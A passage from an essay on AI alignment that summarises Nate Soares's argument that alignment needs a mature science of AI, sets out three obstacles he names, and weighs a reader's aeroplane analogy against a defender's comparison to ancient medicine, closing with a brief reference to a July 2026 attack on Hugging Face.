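Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more trouble of this kind. In 2023 he argued that AI used to be a science that tried to understand minds, and has become the business of training enormous networks whose workings nobody understands well. He thinks alignment needs the science back, and sees three obstacles:

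- Whatever helps researchers understand AI systems well enough to direct them will probably also help make them more powerful, and sooner.
- Without a mature science, officials can't tell a real solution from a false one.
- Some part of the theory will have to work on the first attempt that matters. Newton's laws passed countless tests and still fail for objects moving close to the speed of light.

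One reader answered that this was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building aeroplanes. People often come to understand things by building them, and researchers now have working systems to study, which researchers in 1956 did not. A defender of Soares replied that today's knowledge of language models is much closer to ancient medicine, whose remedies sometimes worked for reasons nobody could explain, than to the Wright brothers' knowledge of flight.

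The third obstacle remains, although the reader is right that a field can be a science and an engineering trade at once. Testing a weaker system to predict a stronger one is like testing a part to predict the whole. It works when the stronger system differs only in degree. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives each side some evidence. Tests of single agents probably could not have predicted it, as Soares would expect. But people noticed it, investigated and had time to change their methods, much as engineers did after a boiler exploded.
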